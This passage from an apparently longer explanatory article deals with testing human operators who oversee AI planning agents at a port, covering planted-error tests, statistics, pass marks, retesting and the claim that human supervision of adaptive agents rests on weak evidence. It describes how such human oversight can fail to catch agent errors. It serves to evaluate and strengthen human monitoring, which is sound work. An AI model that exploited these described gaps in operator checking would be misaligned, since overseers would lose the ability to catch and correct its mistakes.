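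The paper also explains that testers must count false alarms, because an operator scored only on hits could get full marks by rejecting everything. It recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. At the port, testers could include a sound recommendation that looks odd, such as moving drone 6 away from the ferry terminal because the last ferry has been cancelled.

Twenty planted errors are too few to measure the operator's hit rate precisely. At 70%, the 95% interval runs from roughly 48% to 85%. If the port required 80%, this result would not show whether the operator met that standard. Even catching 19 of 20 would leave the lower end of the interval at about 76%. With 80 planted errors and the same 70% hit rate, the interval would narrow to between 59% and 79%, and the operator would clearly fail because the whole interval is below 80%.

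Pooling ten errors from each of eight operators would also give 80 decisions, but the interval would look more precise than it is. One operator may miss the same kind of error every time, so the 80 decisions aren't independent. Testers should report each operator's results as well as the total.

Errors in a fifth of the recommendations, as in the transparency experiments, may also keep operators unusually alert. If the real agent is wrong 2% of the time, a realistic test would need 1,000 recommendations to include 20 errors. At one recommendation every three minutes, that would take 50 hours. A 5% error rate would cut the time to 20 hours, or two and a half shifts, which is a reasonable compromise.

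### Why the approval rate says nothing about oversight

The operator in this example approved 78 of the 100 recommendations. Two others could have done the same test with very different results:

| | Errors rejected (of 20) | Sound advice rejected (of 80) | Approval rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in the example | 14 | 8 | 78% | 1.8 |
| Operator who rejects almost at random | 4 | 18 | 78% | about 0 |
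| More suspicious operator | 18 | 24 | 58% | 1.8 |

An operator who can't tell good advice from bad has the same approval rate as one who catches 70% of the errors. The suspicious operator tells good advice from bad exactly as well as the operator in the example, but rejects advice on less evidence. The port's choice between these two should depend on whether a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection.

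The approval rate also rises as the agent improves. If 2% of recommendations contained errors instead of 20%, the same checking would result in an approval rate of 89%.

Counting the operator's checks isn't enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although their success in finding defects varied substantially. Similarly, a log could show that the port's operator opened the evidence before each approval, but not whether that evidence could have revealed the error.

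Testers should therefore ask operators what was wrong with each recommendation they rejected, because an operator can reject a bad plan for a bad reason. They should also score what the operator did instead. *ReplayRCA* (2026) offers a way to do this by replaying an agent's run to see what difference an intervention made. Its supervisors were AI models, and their unnecessary interventions did almost no harm in that environment. At the port, an unnecessary rejection could leave a jetty unwatched, so testers would need to replay the night in a simulator to find out how much harm it did.

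### Running the test

The person responsible for the port's security should set the pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, an organisation that has already paid for a console will be tempted to accept any score. The marks below are illustrative.

| Staged event | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Drone 5's video freezes on an empty jetty | The operator notices within 30 seconds |
| The planning agent recommends drone 3, which has no night camera, for a job in the dark | The operator rejects it and sends a drone that can do the job |
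| The agent makes a sound recommendation that looks odd | The operator checks it and approves |
| Drone 4 reports that it is filming track 27, but its picture shows a tug | The operator does not treat the job as done |
| The radio link to every drone fails for three minutes | The operator treats the positions as old, and confirms waiting orders when the link returns |
| Three drones leave together in the middle of a task and return an hour later | The operator can name every unwatched sector within a minute of each change |

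Testers should choose operators from the people who will do the job, including both the least experienced and veterans. Veterans are needed because, as Green and colleagues note, experts can miss information that contradicts their expectations. The console's designers shouldn't take part, since they know where every warning appears.

If all the operators pass, the result is stronger evidence when more operators were tested. With six operators, up to 39% of similar people could still fail, at 95% confidence. With 20, that upper limit falls to 14%.

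The main test sessions should each last a full shift. A 20-minute test can't show what happens in the sixth hour of a quiet night, when the operator is bored and track 27 appears. Testers should put some events in the quiet hours and some near the end of the shift. They should run the SAGAT questions in separate, shorter sessions, because an operator who expects a quiz may start memorising the screen.

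The test should also compare the new console with the current one, using the same operators. Green and colleagues recommend this comparison for any system meant to improve awareness, and say the system's requirements should state which level of awareness will improve. Half the operators should start with the new console and half with the old, and each operator should face different but equally hard scenarios on the two. Otherwise, the effect of practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the new console, as may have happened with gaze guidance in the earlier experiments. If the new console misses the pass marks, it is unfit even if it outperforms the old one.

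After each missed event, the testers need to know where supervision failed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a cue is available from whether the operator can detect and interpret it. If the tug's picture never reached the screen, the designers must change the display. If the picture was there but the operator didn't look, the operator may need a better alert. If the operator mistook the tug for track 27, the picture may need a label, or the operator may need more training. The testers should then repeat the test with new scenarios, because both operators and designers will have learned the old ones.

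### Can anyone supervise an agent that keeps changing?

Passing this test shows that these operators could supervise these agents on those nights. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, by Ulysse Richard and colleagues, questions how far such a result applies in service. It reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions that testers make. The last, "supervisability", is that a human operator can act as a control on the system. To do so, the operator needs an accurate idea of how the system behaves, and enough awareness, authority and time to step in before it does something unacceptable.

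The paper argues that agents weaken this assumption in several ways. An agent that adapts can stop behaving as the operator expects, so a single training course is no longer enough. An agent with a memory may act on information it stored earlier that the operator has never seen. An agent that delegates to other agents gives the operator more to watch and less time to stop a mistake before it spreads.

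The port's planted-error test shows how this could happen. Suppose the operator catches 90% of errors about equipment but only 30% of errors about assumptions, such as a wrong ferry time. If two-thirds of the errors concern equipment, the overall hit rate is:

(⅔ × 90%) + (⅓ × 30%) = 70%

Over the next three months, operators correct the agent's equipment errors and it remembers the corrections. Now only a third of its errors concern equipment:

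(⅓ × 90%) + (⅔ × 30%) = 50%

The agent makes fewer mistakes than before, but the operator catches a smaller share of them, so the original test result is out of date even though neither the operator nor the console has changed.

Commanders manage to supervise human subordinates, who also learn, remember and delegate, but they usually have months to get to know them. An agent's behaviour can change with one update or one wrong entry in its memory. Commanders can also question a subordinate about a change in behaviour, but a language model's answer to the same question may not describe what actually influenced it.

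Richard and colleagues examine what testers could do about the other seven assumptions, but not supervisability, because assessing it requires experiments with people, which their review did not cover. They say that nobody can judge whether an operator relies on an agent appropriately without first measuring how the agent normally behaves. They infer from the properties of agents that testing methods are under strain, but they did not test this. Their argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt old test results, but does not prove that supervision fails.

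The paper calls supervisability the largest remaining gap. Until testers have criteria for it, the promise of human oversight "rests on the presence of an operator rather than on evidence". Many agent systems depend on that oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied mainly on people to evaluate the work.

### Logging and retesting in service

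Testing before deployment can't cover everything an agent might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions the agents might take. The port therefore has to keep collecting evidence after the console enters service.

For each recommendation, the log should contain:

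- what the agent recommended, with its software version, the tools and other agents it used, and the stored memories it drew on
- what the operator's screen showed at that moment, including the age of the data
- what the operator did, how long it took, and the reason for any rejection
- what happened afterwards, according to evidence that the agent doesn't control

The agent's stored memories need the same source and time labels as the facts on the map. According to Richard and colleagues, developers seldom add these labels.

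The log should include checking time because systems with similar accuracy can take different amounts of time to check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

To detect changes in the agent, the port could keep a frozen copy of the version that passed. Richard and colleagues suggest regularly giving such a copy a sample of real inputs and comparing its output with that of the agent in service. Because agents can answer the same input differently each time, the port must first measure how often the frozen copy's own answers differ between runs. If they differ in 8 of 200 cases, and the agent in service later differs from the copy in 22 of 200, chance probably doesn't explain the increase.

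Some of those differences may be improvements, so a person has to review them. The frozen copy should never be updated, because a slow decline could go unnoticed if the baseline changed along with it.

Operators need checking too, so the port could plant one false recommendation per shift, after telling them about the practice. Software outside the agent would block the action if the operator approved it. After 20 shifts, the port would have results from another 20 planted errors, at a realistic frequency and under real working conditions. The port should suspend these tests during emergencies, because they would take time the operator needs.

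The results should have an expiry date and a named person responsible for renewing them. Some changes should trigger a retest sooner:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New model, tool or type of agent | The full planted-error test, the link failure and the change in fleet size |
| The agent differs from its frozen copy more than usual | Planted errors of whatever new kinds the differences reveal |
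| More recommendations per hour than in the original test | Response times, workload and hit rate at the new pace |
| A lasting correction to the agent's memory | Whether every agent that used the old fact has stopped using it |
| No declared change for six months, though the agent's memory has grown | A short version of the planted-error test |

### Weaknesses of the research

A buyer can't replace these tests with published studies, because most studies differ from the port in several ways at once. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems. Most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* similarly criticizes research on AI oversight for often using artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

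Students and cadets took part in the map study, the gaze-guidance experiments and many others. They may miss things that a harbour officer would catch, which makes a console look worse than it is. But during an experiment they are also fresh, know that researchers are watching and have no other duties. This makes the console look better, and the effects won't necessarily cancel out.

FleetScape's six pilots are too few to show how often a rare and serious mistake occurs. A non-significant result from a small group is also weak evidence that two displays are equally good.

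Most of the simulated sessions lasted less than an hour. Sessions this short can show that operators become overloaded, but not how their checking changes after three months with an agent that is nearly always right. That is probably the most important question for the port, which can answer it only by monitoring operators once the system is in service.

Most of the transparency experiments relied on scripted agents. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023) compare test environments by how much team members depend on one another, how closely the task resembles the real one and how sophisticated the agents are. They found no robust definition of agent sophistication, so two studies of "AI agents" may have little in common.

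Scripts have an advantage because every operator faces the same errors and the testers know the right answers. A real language model may make different errors for each operator, which would make scores hard to compare. The port could record a real agent's recommendations and replay them to everyone, but a recording can't respond when the operator corrects it. Testers would need recordings to measure the hit rate and a live agent to test whether operators can correct its mistakes.
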